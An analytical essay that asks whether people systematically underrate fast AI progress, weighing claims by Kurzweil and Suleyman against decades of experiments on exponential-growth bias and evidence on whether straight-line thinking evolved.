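# Are people biased toward underrating rapid AI change?

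## The claim and what would show it to be true

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since about 2010, and many people who write about it think that the public, and often the experts too, underestimate how quickly. They usually explain this by saying that people expect change to come in steady steps, while the computing power behind AI, and by some measures its abilities, grow exponentially. On this view, people assume the future will continue at the pace of the recent past, and so greatly underestimate what is coming. If that is right, governments and firms that trust their intuition will prepare too slowly. The claim also implies that anyone who expects less from AI is biased, so it needs more support than a plausible psychological explanation.

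### Who makes the claim

The best-known version of the claim is in Ray Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Kurzweil, an American inventor, contrasts an "intuitive linear view" of the future with a "historical exponential view". He argues that people expect progress to continue at the rate they have recently experienced, because recent events dominate memory and a short piece of any curve looks straight. In his view, even well-informed forecasters therefore project today's pace over the next ten or a hundred years, although the pace is rising. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he traced the habit to a time when people had to guess where an animal they glimpsed in a field would be a moment later. They did this by assuming it moved in a straight line, and he said that method is still "hard-wired" in our brains.

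Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, argues in *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time* (MIT Technology Review, 2026) that "we evolved for a linear world", in which walking for twice as long takes you twice as far. He thinks this intuition served people well on the savannah but fails them badly with AI. His main evidence is the growth in computation used to train leading systems. By his figures, it rose from about 10¹⁴ operations for early systems to over 10²⁶ for today's largest, a trillionfold increase since he began work on AI in 2010. (He calls this training data, but the unit he gives measures computation.) He writes that sceptics keep wrongly predicting that progress will stall.

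Other writers cite the physicist Albert Bartlett, who told audiences that humanity's greatest shortcoming was its "inability to understand the exponential function". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) quotes him, suggests that AI may be another example of this shortcoming, and warns that policymakers "risk underestimating" how fast and disruptive the change will be. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) also cites Bartlett's remark, and credits the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari with similar ideas.

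Bartlett put together his lecture "Arithmetic, Population and Energy" in 1969, according to Resilience's *Albert Bartlett*. His famous example is a bottle of bacteria that double every minute and fill it at noon. Five minutes before noon, the bottle is still 97% empty. Toback (2026), in *The AI Bottle*, applies this to AI and asks when AI will fill its own bottle. But the bacteria's growth has to stop because the bottle has a fixed size, whereas most writers on AI use Bartlett to argue that growth will continue further than people think. Bartlett's remark is about how badly people judge doubling, and it isn't evidence that any particular thing will keep doubling.

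### Growth by adding and growth by multiplying

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in each equal period, and exponentially if it is multiplied by the same factor. Kurzweil's example in the 2009 interview is that thirty steps of one bring you to 30, while thirty doublings bring you to about a billion. Exponential growth can also be slow. Savings that earn 1% a year grow exponentially but take about seventy years to double.

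That wait is the doubling time, which stays constant as long as growth is exponential. A quantity that starts at S and has a doubling time of T reaches S × 2^(t/T) after time t. Bartlett taught a shortcut for slow growth, which is to divide 70 by the percentage growth rate. At 7% a year, the doubling time is ten years, which he illustrated with Vail ski tickets that cost $5 in 1963 and $10 in 1973. The shortcut is inaccurate for fast growth. Something that triples every year grows by 200% a year, so the shortcut gives a doubling time of about four months, when the true figure is seven and a half.

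Writers on AI describe fast growth. Suleyman's trillionfold rise over sixteen years is about forty doublings, or one roughly every five months. O'Neill and colleagues use the time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. They assume it doubles every seven months, so it more than triples each year and grows over a thousandfold in six years. They describe this as AI becoming a thousand times "as capable", though they add that nobody yet knows whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

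Straight-line extrapolation here means forecasting that a quantity will change by the same amount in each future period as it did in the last one. It doesn't refer to a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where equal distances stand for equal multiples and exponential growth also looks straight. Suppose a quantity was 50 last year, is 100 now, and will keep doubling every year. A straight-line forecaster sees a gain of 50 and adds 50 a year.

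| Years ahead | Straight-line forecast | Actual value | Forecast as a share of the actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 200 | 75% |
| 2 | 200 | 400 | 50% |
| 5 | 350 | 3,200 | 11% |
| 10 | 600 | 102,400 | 0.6% |

A forecaster can also underrate exponential growth without assuming a straight line. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) recalls biochemists who in 1990 doubted that anyone could transcribe the human genome in fifteen years. They had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it and expected the whole to take a century or more. At a constant rate it would have taken ten thousand years, so they must already have allowed for a great deal of acceleration. Output that grew by 7% a year, for example, would have finished the job in about 97 years. On this reading, they expected exponential growth but chose too low a rate. That is a different mistake from the linear extrapolation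 Kurzweil accuses them of, and it would need a different correction.

### The argument in four premises

Put as an argument, the claim runs like this:

1. People underestimate exponential growth.
2. The tendency is evolved, so it is general and hard to correct.
3. AI progress is growth of that kind.
4. People's beliefs about AI come from extrapolating in this way.

So people systematically underrate how fast AI will change things.

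Laboratory experiments support the claim of underestimation, since people asked to continue a multiplying series tend to guess too low. Suleyman cites figures for computation to support the claim that AI progress is exponential, although *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) objects that he sometimes treats such growth as a built-in property of technology.

The conclusion depends on the last premise, that people form their views of AI by extrapolating, but proponents seldom argue for it. Someone who thinks AI is overrated because a chatbot got a question about their taxes wrong has not extrapolated, and neither has someone who repeats what a trusted columnist wrote. If people mostly form their views of AI in these ways, then a proven weakness at continuing number series explains very little about those views.

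Suleyman begins by saying that the habit evolved, but this is the premise least necessary to his argument. People might have picked up the habit at school, or from living among things that mostly change slowly, and they would still underrate AI. But if evolution gave everyone the habit, then experts have it too, and warning people about it will do little good.

People could also underrate rapid AI change even if the argument for why they do so is wrong. Kurzweil describes another possible cause besides straight-line thinking, which he calls "scientist's pessimism". Researchers are so deep in the difficulties of their current problem that they miss where the whole field is going, and forget that they will have better tools later. Evidence that people underrate AI would therefore not by itself show that straight-line thinking is the cause.

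### Four different conclusions

"How fast AI will change things" is also vague. It can refer to scores on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks researchers use to grade AI systems. It can also refer to adoption, which is how much people and firms use the systems, or to economic effects such as growth and lost jobs. Sometimes the writer means that people should act sooner.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) is mostly about test results. Its example of "exponential blindness" is a preprint by University of Pennsylvania researchers, who argued that the apparently exponential rise in time horizons was an S-shaped curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off near a limit. On the day the preprint appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that kept to the exponential trend. Suleyman's trillionfold figure is even less direct evidence, because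 it measures what goes into AI systems, not what comes out.

Benchmark scores alone don't show how AI will affect the economy. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI examined the link between the two using GDPval, a benchmark of realistic job tasks that OpenAI built with hundreds of experts. Epoch AI considers GDPval well made but calls the idea of predicting job automation from benchmarks "fundamentally flawed". A person could forecast every score correctly and still be very wrong about employment.

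Urgency is different again, because it is a judgement about what to do, and later events can't show it to be right or wrong as they can a forecast. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists, bankers and policymakers at an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok to expect "significant, rapid change", in a speech he published in *Import AI 477* (2026). A listener could accept that forecast and think it too early to regulate, while someone who expects slow progress could want rules now because they take years to write.

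Writers on AI often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the next. In *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, a Substack blogger reasons from task lengths that double every seven months to an economy that might double in a year, but concedes that progress could plateau. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes from forecasters who guessed too low on benchmarks to a society whose whole preparation is "fundamentally miscalibrated". Either inference might be sound, but a low guess about a mathematics test doesn't establish it. Williams (2026) makes a related distinction in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, where he argues that the boldest predictions about AI each combine a view of direction with a view of speed and scale, so a reader can accept the direction and still doubt the dates. People could well underestimate test scores and overestimate adoption at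 the same time, in which case "people underrate AI" would be only half right and not very useful.

### Errors, biases and a fair test

Suppose that in January a forecaster predicts the scores AI systems will reach by December on ten benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, programming and translation, and all ten predictions turn out too low. If each prediction were equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others, this would happen about once in a thousand tries, which would suggest that the forecaster is biased. But if all ten scores rose because every developer copied a training method that a laboratory published in April, the misses have a single cause and are about as much evidence of bias as one miss.

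A bias, or systematic error, keeps its direction over many independent judgements, and the person could have avoided it with what was known at the time. The invented forecaster's record so far meets neither condition. It would begin to meet the first if the forecaster made the same error year after year, each time from a new cause. It would begin to meet the second if laboratories had produced a method of that kind in most of the previous eight years, because leaving out something so regular is an avoidable mistake, even though nobody could have described the method in advance.

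A fair test of the claim needs independent outcomes, which in practice means outcomes from different years and with different causes. Twenty benchmarks in one good year are close to a single observation. The test also needs forecasts that people wrote down beforehand, with a quantity and a date. According to the Foundation for American Innovation post, dismissiveness about language models was the norm after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. That may well be accurate, but a recollection of the general mood can't be scored against what happened.

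The harder requirement is that nobody should pick the questions after seeing the answers. The Substack blogger supports the charge of linear thinking with the early spread of COVID-19 and the growth of solar power, two cases where people who trusted the exponential trend were right. Trends that fizzled make worse anecdotes and seldom get into essays. In *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, a reader on the forum LessWrong similarly complains that Kurzweil seems to have cherry-picked his examples and left out the many technologies that broke his law. A fair test would choose the questions in advance, or use every question from a forecasting contest, and would also count forecasts that were too high. Kurzweil grants that such misses happen, as when share prices in the internet bubble of 1997 to 2000 ran far ahead of even exponential growth.

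He also makes his own version of the claim hard to test. He writes that people overestimate what technology can do in the short term because they leave out necessary details, and underestimate it in the long term because they ignore exponential growth. Unless someone says where the short term ends, an error in either direction fits his claim. Straight-line extrapolation alone would produce a more specific pattern, shown in the table above. Forecasts of a steadily doubling quantity should run a little low at one year and much lower at five and ten. If a quantity doubles once a year and a forecast is already far too low after a few months, the forecaster has made some other mistake.

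## What experiments show about judging exponential growth

For about fifty years, psychologists and economists have tested the first premise, that people underestimate exponential growth, and they mostly agree that it is true. They disagree about why people guess too low. The size of the error depends so much on how the experimenter presents the growth that no single figure for it means much.

### The founding experiment

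Most of this research goes back to a 1975 paper by Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria, who showed people five successive values of a growing index and asked for an intuitive guess at a later one. A typical series in this research is 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index would reach about 22,000 five years later. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants in the 1975 study guessed less than half the right answer, and two-thirds guessed less than a tenth of it.

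Wagenaar and Sagaria also fitted a formula to the guesses. When a series grew by a factor of e^b in each period, where e is about 2.718 and b is the growth rate, people answered as if the factor were α·e^(βb). Here β is the share of the growth rate that a person takes into account, and α is a general willingness to name big figures, whatever the growth rate. Both equal 1 for an accurate person. In the 1975 data, α was 1 or slightly more, and β was usually below 0.2.

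Suppose a quantity is now 1 and doubles every four months. In two years it will double six times and reach 64. Someone who extends a straight line from the last four months, when it rose from 0.5 to 1, adds 0.5 six times and predicts 4. In the 1975 model, with α at 1 and β at 0.2, a person perceives each doubling as growth by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15. They expect about 15% growth every four months instead of 100%, and predict about 2.3.

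So the person in the model does worse than the straight-line forecaster, because they expect exponential growth at too low a rate, as Kurzweil's biochemists seem to have done. With α at 1.1 the model gives about 4.1, almost the same as the straight line, so we can't tell the two mistakes apart from one guess. Wagenaar and Timmers pointed to better evidence in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978). When people extended a series one year at a time, they used the same multiplier at every step, whereas a straight-line forecaster's multiplier would shrink from one step to the next.

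Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, reviews a seminal and increasingly cited study from this early work on how laypeople extrapolate exponential growth, and judges it seriously flawed. He takes it as a reminder that experienced researchers also readily underestimate exponential dynamics. Other teams later found underestimation too, using different participants and questions, so a flaw in one study doesn't undo their results. But it is a good reason not to rely on exact values from the 1970s, some of which come from a few dozen students.

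### Do people draw straight lines?

One of those small studies tested the straight-line explanation with falling series. A straight line drawn through a falling exponential series soon drops below zero, so a straight-line forecaster would predict too much change. In 1977 Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, gave 35 students in Utrecht 21 falling series, with thirty seconds for each. Some of the students had to say where the series would stand five years later. The best quarter got it right. The median student took in between 54% and 65% of the growth rate, far more than people manage with rising series, but the guesses still tended to show too little change, which straight-line forecasting can't produce.

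Timmers and Wagenaar thought that rising series are too hard to judge because the answer lies far above any number on the page, and people have only a feeling that it must be large to guide them. With a falling series, the answer lies between the last number and zero.

Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, found more straight-line thinking in a much better sample. They asked a representative group of Americans to compare the values of financial assets, and paid them for accuracy. The participants worked online and could use calculators or ask a friend. Levy and Tasoff describe each person by a score, s, for how much of the interest they expect to earn further interest. It is as if the rest went under the mattress. Someone who hears that a sum grows at rate i for T periods then expects it to multiply by:

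(1 + s·i)^T + (1 − s)·i·T

Scores run from 0, for people who treat exponential growth as a straight line, to 1, for people who judge it accurately. About a third of the sample scored 0, the median was 0.6, and 96% scored below 1. Age and education made no difference.

They also object to the 1975 model because it implies that people make errors even over a single period, before any compounding, whereas three-quarters of their participants got that case exactly right. Their biased participants put the value of a shrinking asset too low, as people do when they assume a straight-line decline, while the Utrecht students tended to guess too high. The reason may be that the students had to work out the rate from a column of numbers, while a question about interest states it. The older experiments mostly tested whether people could work out a rate, which is a separate skill from applying one.

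Some of the errors had nothing to do with exponentials. When Levy and Tasoff asked about an account with regular payments into it, a third of the answers were lower than the sum of the payments, so the people who gave them either couldn't add the payments or didn't try.

Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people on scatterplots and varied four things:

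- **The trend.** People continued linear trends precisely and with almost no bias, but consistently underestimated exponential ones when the data were noisy.
- **The response.** It didn't matter whether people pointed to a place on the graph or named a number. This counts against the idea that they see the curve correctly and merely shy away from saying large numbers.
- **The axis.** A logarithmic vertical axis reduced the error.
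- **The noise.** So did a clean curve in place of scattered points.

Participants who knew more mathematics also did better. The best description Ciccione and colleagues found was that people sometimes mistake a noisy exponential for a quadratic curve, whose gains grow by a fixed amount each time. People who make this mistake notice that growth is speeding up, but their forecasts fall further below the actual values with every step.

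Here is what each account predicts for the invented quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every four months.

| Way of forecasting | Value after two years |
|---|---|
| Correct | 64 |
| Score of 0.6, the median American | 19 |
| Quadratic curve through the last three values | 9 |
| Score of 0, a third of Americans | 7 |
| Straight line from the last gain | 4 |
| 1975 model with α = 1 and β = 0.2 | 2.3 |

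(The person with a score of 0 does better than the straight-line forecaster because they know the current rate and add 1 each time, while the other repeats the last gain of 0.5.)

All the forecasts are too low, so the premise holds whichever account is right. But correcting a low forecast for the bias would mean multiplying it by something between 3 and 28, and the experiments don't show which number to use. Some definitions of the bias also assume one account is right. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the protocol for a systematic review, takes its definition from two economists who call the bias a "pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions". That describes only some of the people in these experiments.

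### Guesses during the pandemic

COVID-19 let researchers study how people judge real growth that they cared about. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, ran three online studies with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the past five days. On average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Their guesses rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, which Lammers and colleagues connect with President Trump playing down the virus.

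The effect of political views in that last result suggests that the error didn't come only from how people judge curves. These participants were also recalling news about the past, so their guesses depended on what they had read and whom they believed, as well as on any sense of growth.

Predictions were also usually too low. In Ryan and Evers (2021), participants underestimated later case numbers in 77% of their predictions and overestimated them in 23%.

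### How much the presentation matters

Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked 227 people three questions on 25 and 26 March 2020, when newspapers were writing a lot about exponential growth. Nearly all the participants were students at Swiss universities, and the study excluded students of mathematics, science and engineering. Each question described a country with 974 infections and asked for an intuitive guess about what would happen over 30 days. Half the participants were given the speed of the epidemic as a daily growth rate, and the other half were given the same speed as a doubling time.

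| Question | Correct answer | Median guess, given the growth rate | Median guess, given the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with slow growth (9% a day, or doubling every 8 days) | 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases with fast growth (26% a day, or doubling every 3 days) | 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by cutting fast growth to slow growth | 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

When growth is slow and people are given the doubling time instead of the growth rate, the bias nearly disappears. The median guess is slightly too high, and only 41% of the students guessed too low, compared with 65% of those given the growth rate. The doubling time still helps a lot when growth is fast, but 67% guessed too low, compared with 90%. It probably helps because people can double a number in their heads. Ten doublings of 974 make about a million, and rounding 974 up to 1,000 and stopping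 after eight doublings gives 256,000.

The medians in the growth-rate group don't fit a straight line either. Adding 26% of 974 every day for 30 days gives about 8,600 cases, and the median student said 15,000. That student allowed for some compounding but still fell short by a factor of more than sixty.

Students did worst on the third question, which asked about the effect of slowing the epidemic. If they had subtracted one of their own forecasts from the other, their error would have been no larger than those forecasts implied, but most didn't do that. Among students who saw this question first, the answers came to only about 37% of the gap between their own two forecasts in the growth-rate group, and 14% in the doubling-time group. This matters outside epidemiology because policy arguments are often about changing the pace of a trend. Someone could have a fair idea of where a trend is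 heading and still badly misjudge the effect of speeding it up or slowing it down.

Knowing about the bias didn't protect most participants from it. When Schonger and Sele asked how others had done on the fast-growth question, 83% of the growth-rate group and 91% of the doubling-time group correctly said that most people had guessed too low, but most of those who said this had also guessed too low.

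Timmers and Wagenaar showed some of their students the same falling series with a level marked, and asked in which year the series would reach it. The right answer was always 1980. Even the third-quartile answer, well towards the weaker end, was 1980 or 1982. Schonger and Sele tried something similar with their epidemic. In an earlier paper on the same experiment, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, they report the bias in the versions that asked for numbers of cases, and suggest asking how much time a measure would gain. If this holds generally, people should find it easier to answer "when will AI be able to do this?" than "how good will AI be in 2030?", even though both answers depend on the same trend.

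In the early experiments, graphs were harder than tables, with β about 0.04 for graphs and 0.20 for numbers. Timmers and Wagenaar also showed 27 students pairs of curves, one rising and one falling, and asked which would reach the edge of the chart first. Both curves always reached the edge at the same time, but the students picked the falling one 67% of the time.

Logarithmic axes, on which exponential growth looks straight, help because people are good at continuing straight lines. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of invented epidemics, on axes of different types and ranges, and asked for the number of cases on day 30. Guesses were worst on an ordinary axis that ran up to 10,000, which squashed the early growth into the bottom of the chart, as happens when a newspaper plots a new outbreak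 beside an old one. On a logarithmic axis the range made no difference, and for the slowest of the five epidemics the guesses were close to correct. For the faster ones people still guessed too low, and a logarithmic axis was little or no better than an ordinary one with a sensible range. Unlike most newspaper readers, the volunteers had also just had logarithmic scales explained to them.

Seeing more data points can make people underestimate exponential growth more. Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students the same growth, for example from 3 to 148, as three, five or seven numbers. Those who saw three numbers made guesses about three times as high as those who saw seven. Wagenaar and Timmers think people judge how fast a series grows from its first few increases, which are smaller when the same growth is split into more points. If so, someone who follows a technology through weekly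 news may sense less growth than someone who checks once a year, though the experiment didn't test this.

The evidence on training is mixed. A simple graphical lesson had no effect in Levy and Tasoff's study. Lammers and colleagues had more success in their second study, where a few sentences warned participants that many people wrongly expect linear growth and mentioned that US coronavirus cases were doubling every three days. Guesses moved partway towards the true curve, and support for social distancing rose. In their third study, all participants knew the doubling time, but those who guessed in five steps of three days each gave final figures 173% higher than those who went straight to day 15.

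Lammers and colleagues suggest that their instructions worked because people were frightened of the virus and ready to listen. The instructions may instead have worked because the short one gave participants the growth rate of what they had to estimate, and the five steps split a hard calculation into five easy ones. Neither result shows that participants got better at judging exponential growth in general.

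Writers on AI already tend to use the easier formats, quoting doubling times of a few months and drawing their charts on logarithmic axes. A reader who follows those charts should be less prone to the bias than someone told a growth rate, though not free of it. Six years of growth with a seven-month doubling time is about ten doublings, as many as the Swiss students faced in the fast epidemic. Even when students were given the doubling time, the median guess was only a quarter of the right answer.

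### What the tasks leave out

Wagenaar and Timmers asked participants what value a series would reach "provided that the process goes on uninhibited". Without some such condition, there would be no correct answer to compare the guesses with. Outside the laboratory, nobody supplies it. Someone who wants to know how good AI will be in five years has to decide whether the growth will continue, and this is most of the difficulty.

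Some participants may not have fully accepted the condition. Wagenaar and Timmers introduced their task by mentioning pollution, inflation and energy consumption. Anyone who knows from experience that these don't rise 150-fold in five years might reasonably give a low number. The psychologists Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers have argued that trend damping, the habit of forecasting a weaker trend than the data show, can be reasonable for similar reasons.

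A sensible expectation that growth will slow can't explain all of the underestimation, though. People don't expect a savings account to run out of room to grow, yet when Levy and Tasoff asked about interest, 96% of people underestimated compounding. In Hutzler and colleagues' invented epidemics, daily growth fell from 100% at the start to less than 30% by the end, and people still mostly guessed too low. People have a real weakness in judging exponential growth, and they would have it even if every trend continued forever. How much it affects forecasts about something people know well is unclear, because almost all of these experiments were designed to exclude such knowledge.

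The pandemic studies are harder to interpret because the growth rate changed as people responded to the virus. In the third study by Lammers and colleagues, a participant who reasoned correctly from the three-day doubling time would have expected cases to multiply by 32 in 15 days. Real US cases grew much less than that because people stayed at home and states closed businesses. Participants who underestimated the growth implied by the doubling time may well have predicted the actual number of cases more accurately.

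The tasks also give people only twenty or thirty seconds and no calculator. That is a good way to test intuition, but professional AI forecasters have spreadsheets. Levy and Tasoff's participants had tools available and did badly anyway, so access to a calculator isn't enough if people don't realise they need it.

Unlike a number series, a real trend can speed up or slow down because of an unexpected event. Ostinelli and Luna (2024), in *Acceleration Neglect in Trend Extrapolations*, found that people give too little weight to how much a trend can accelerate, relative to how much it can decelerate. They trace this to a naive understanding of physics, as if a trend were a moving object with momentum. This error is separate from exponential growth bias, and it would lower the forecasts even of someone who had read the existing trend perfectly and knew that a new discovery might change it.

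## Whether straight-line thinking is evolved

People in these experiments mostly guess too low, but the experiments don't show how this tendency arose. Kurzweil and Suleyman both attribute it to evolution. Kurzweil gives the example of a hunter who had to guess where a half-seen animal would be next, and Suleyman that of a person walking on the savannah. Researchers have tested some of this explanation's predictions, often while studying something else.

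### The argument from mismatch

Evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that helped an animal's ancestors does harm in new surroundings. The usual example is the human appetite for sugar. Applied to forecasting, the argument is that for most of human history, the guesses that decided whether someone lived covered seconds or days. Over such spans an antelope or a walker moves at a roughly steady rate, so people who assumed the latest rate of change would continue got good answers fast. They ate more often, had more children and passed the habit on. Computing power then grew rapidly within a single lifetime, too quickly for natural selection to respond, and the old rule now gives bad answers.

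If straight-line thinking is evolved, it should appear early in childhood, be hard to unlearn, and turn up across cultures, including among people who never went to school. Even that evidence wouldn't settle the matter, because children everywhere see things move at steady speeds and could all learn the habit from them.

In *The roots of rationality*, Bhui, Dorst and colleagues list six ways a mind can come to fit its surroundings, including genetic evolution, learning within one lifetime and cultural evolution. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that any assumption a learner relies on will mislead it in some environment. So the failure of a straight-line rule on exponential growth is not evidence that the rule is ancient, because a recently learned rule would also fail in some environment.

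### The pull of the straight line

The best evidence that people lean towards straight lines comes from a laboratory version of Chinese whispers, played by 288 psychology students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette. Each student saw a horizontal bar on a screen and set the height of a vertical bar to match a hidden rule. For the first fifty trials, the computer showed the right height after each attempt. The student then did fifty more without feedback, and those answers became the training examples for the next student. Each chain ran for nine students.

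Some chains started from a rising straight line, in which longer horizontal bars went with taller vertical ones, and some from a falling straight line, in which longer horizontal bars went with shorter vertical ones. Others started from a U-shaped curve or from random pairs. After nine students, 28 of the 32 chains had arrived at the rising straight line. Three had arrived at a falling straight line, and one showed no clear pattern.

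Probability theory explains why such a chain reveals what people expect. Suppose each student has the same prior, p(h), which is how likely each rule h seems before any examples. After seeing examples d, the student picks a rule with probability p(h|d), given by Bayes's rule, and uses it to produce new examples. If one generation's rules are distributed according to the prior, their examples have probability p(d) = Σ p(d|h)p(h), summed over rules. The next generation's rules then have probability Σ p(h|d)p(d), summed over examples, which equals p(h). Under fairly general conditions, a chain converges to the prior whatever examples it starts with.

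These students had a strong prior for straight lines, but that doesn't show they were born with it, since they had spent about twelve years in schools that teach the straight-line graph first. They were also learning how one length relates to another, which is a different task from predicting what will happen next year.

### Trends without schooling

Evidence from people who have never seen a graph would help show whether straight-line thinking is evolved. In *Trend judgment as a perceptual building block of graphicacy and mathematics* (2023), Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and colleagues flashed scatterplots for a tenth of a second and asked whether the dots were going up or down. They tested 3,943 volunteers online, 27 French six-year-olds, and 87 Himba people from villages in northern Namibia, including 39 adults with no schooling.

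In every group, the answers followed the number a statistician would compute to decide whether a trend is real:

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation and n is the number of dots. With a correlation of 0.5, six dots give a t of about 1.2 and 66 dots give about 4.6, so the same scatter is much stronger evidence when there are more dots. People without any schooling responded as if they knew this. Their median precision score was 0.32, above the six-year-olds' 0.12 but below the online volunteers' 1.26, though unfamiliarity with tablets may explain part of the gap with the volunteers.

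The study shows that people can see a straight trend without being taught, which looks like the early, cross-cultural ability that the mismatch argument requires. But it doesn't show whether people expect trends to be straight, because every trend in it was straight and nobody had to forecast anything.

The ability may also have evolved for seeing how objects are tilted. In *The Neural Bases of Graphical Perception*, Ciccione and Dehaene (2026) scanned the brains of twenty people with a university background in science or mathematics. They found that judging a scatterplot's trend engaged a region that also responds when people judge which way a fork or a wrench is tilted. People asked to draw a trend line put it along the long axis of the cloud of dots, as if the cloud were a tilted object, although that isn't the best line for the data. Baboons can also judge whether a scatterplot trends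 up or down. Ciccione and Dehaene suggest that graphs, which are only about three centuries old, use brain circuits that already existed for seeing how objects lie. They call their evidence initial and tentative. If they are right, people could have inherited the ability without their ancestors gaining anything from forecasting.

### A sense of number that works in multiples

Other evidence suggests that people don't think linearly without being taught to. In *Log or Linear?*, Dehaene, Izard and colleagues (2008) tested 33 Mundurucu adults and children in the Brazilian Amazon, who had little or no schooling and whose language has few number words. Each person saw a line on a screen with one dot at the left end and ten dots at the right. They were then given other numbers, as dots, tones or spoken words, and pointed to where each belonged on the line.

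The Mundurucu put 3 or 4 in the middle of a line from 1 to 10, where a ruler would have 5.5. Their answer is close to the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 3.16 (1 × 3.16 = 3.16, and 3.16 × 3.16 ≈ 10). American adults spaced numerals evenly but drifted towards logarithmic spacing with tones and with large groups of dots, which are hard to count. Western kindergarteners also space numbers roughly logarithmically, and may put 10 near the middle of a line from 0 to 100. They switch to even spacing between the first and fourth grades.

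Mundurucu over forty hadn't made the switch to even spacing, so maturing doesn't cause it, but school seems to. Mundurucu with more than two years of education spaced Portuguese numerals evenly, though they still spaced dots and Mundurucu number words logarithmically. Dehaene and colleagues suggest that evolution may have favoured the logarithmic code because it is compact and covers a wide range of sizes with the same relative precision. If so, the slogan that we evolved for a linear world is backwards, and the evenly spaced number line is a modern invention.

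Critics of this reading proposed that people have an evenly spaced sense of number that gets blurrier as numbers grow. In *Response to Comment on "Log or linear?"* (2009), Dehaene's team granted that where people point may not reflect their inner scale, but argued that the rival account needs extra assumptions that create new problems. *Money counts*, a paper on how people picture sums of money, mentions the possibility that people solve the task by judging proportions and have no inner number line. Research on preschoolers is mixed, according to *More linear than log?*. Yupno adults in Papua New Guinea put numbers only at the two ends of the line, and *Number Concepts without Number Lines in an Indigenous Group* describes them as understanding number without laying it out in space. This evidence makes a logarithmic sense of number look less universal than the Mundurucu study suggested, but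 it doesn't support an inborn, evenly spaced one either.

### Why thinking in multiples doesn't produce good forecasts

If people naturally sense numbers as multiples, exponential growth should be easy for them. On a natural logarithmic scale, the series from the early experiments, 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, becomes roughly 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Five more equal steps lead to 10, which corresponds to about 22,000.

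A person still has to convert the position back into a number, and this step magnifies small errors. Stopping at position 8 instead of 10 is a modest mistake about distance, but the number at position 8 is about 3,000, which is more than seven times too low. Such errors explain why a feel for multiples gives so little protection, but they should go both ways, so they don't explain why people nearly always guess low.

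The sense of number also applies to quantities a person can see or hear, but it doesn't supply a rule for continuing them. Adding the last gain of 93 five more times gives 613, while repeating the last step on a logarithmic scale gives the right answer. Both methods extend a straight line, but on different scales, so a preference for straight lines can't fully explain the error.

In Wagenaar and Sagaria's 1975 model, people's forecasts fall between linear growth and accurate exponential growth. They make a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but it climbs at perhaps a fifth of the right rate. Ciccione and colleagues found that charts with a logarithmic axis help people, which also suggests that an inner logarithmic scale isn't enough on its own.

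### How steady was the ancestral world?

The mismatch argument depends on a past in which things mostly changed at steady rates, but many things didn't. Fire spreads from whatever is already burning, mice breed in proportion to their numbers, and each person with a fever can infect several others. Bacteria that double every half hour in warm meat multiply more than 65,000-fold in eight hours. Other things changed in cycles. Nights lengthen in autumn but shorten again after midwinter, so extending the autumn trend in a straight line would have given the wrong forecast.

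A defender of the argument can reply that people seldom needed to forecast growth of this kind. They could avoid bad meat by its smell without estimating the bacteria, and stamp out every spark without knowing how big the fire would have become. The growth also ended quickly. In a band of thirty people, if cases of an illness keep doubling from a single person, everyone is infected after about five doublings.

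It is fair to reply that nobody needed to forecast multiplying growth, but this changes the argument. If so, selection would not have favored any rule for forecasting it, right or wrong. People would simply lack the skill, as they lack the skill to divide seven-digit numbers in their heads, and a misapplied savannah instinct would add nothing to the explanation.

The argument is stronger without the claim about a linear world. Over a short enough time, a straight line approximates almost any smooth trend. If a quantity doubles every year, adding yesterday's gain to today's value predicts tomorrow's value to within about four parts in a million. A straight-line habit could therefore have served people well even among fires and epidemics, as long as they looked only a short way ahead. The mismatch would then come from how far ahead people now try to see, and would affect forecasts of AI for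 2035 far more than forecasts for next month.

### Can people unlearn it?

In *Perception of inflation*, Jones (1984) reanalysed an experiment in which Canadians saw the price of an object rise over four years from $0.61 to $1.04, $1.76 and $3.00. They were told that inflation would stay at 70% a year and asked what the object would cost after another thirteen years. The median answer was $20.70, while the correct answer is $2,971.

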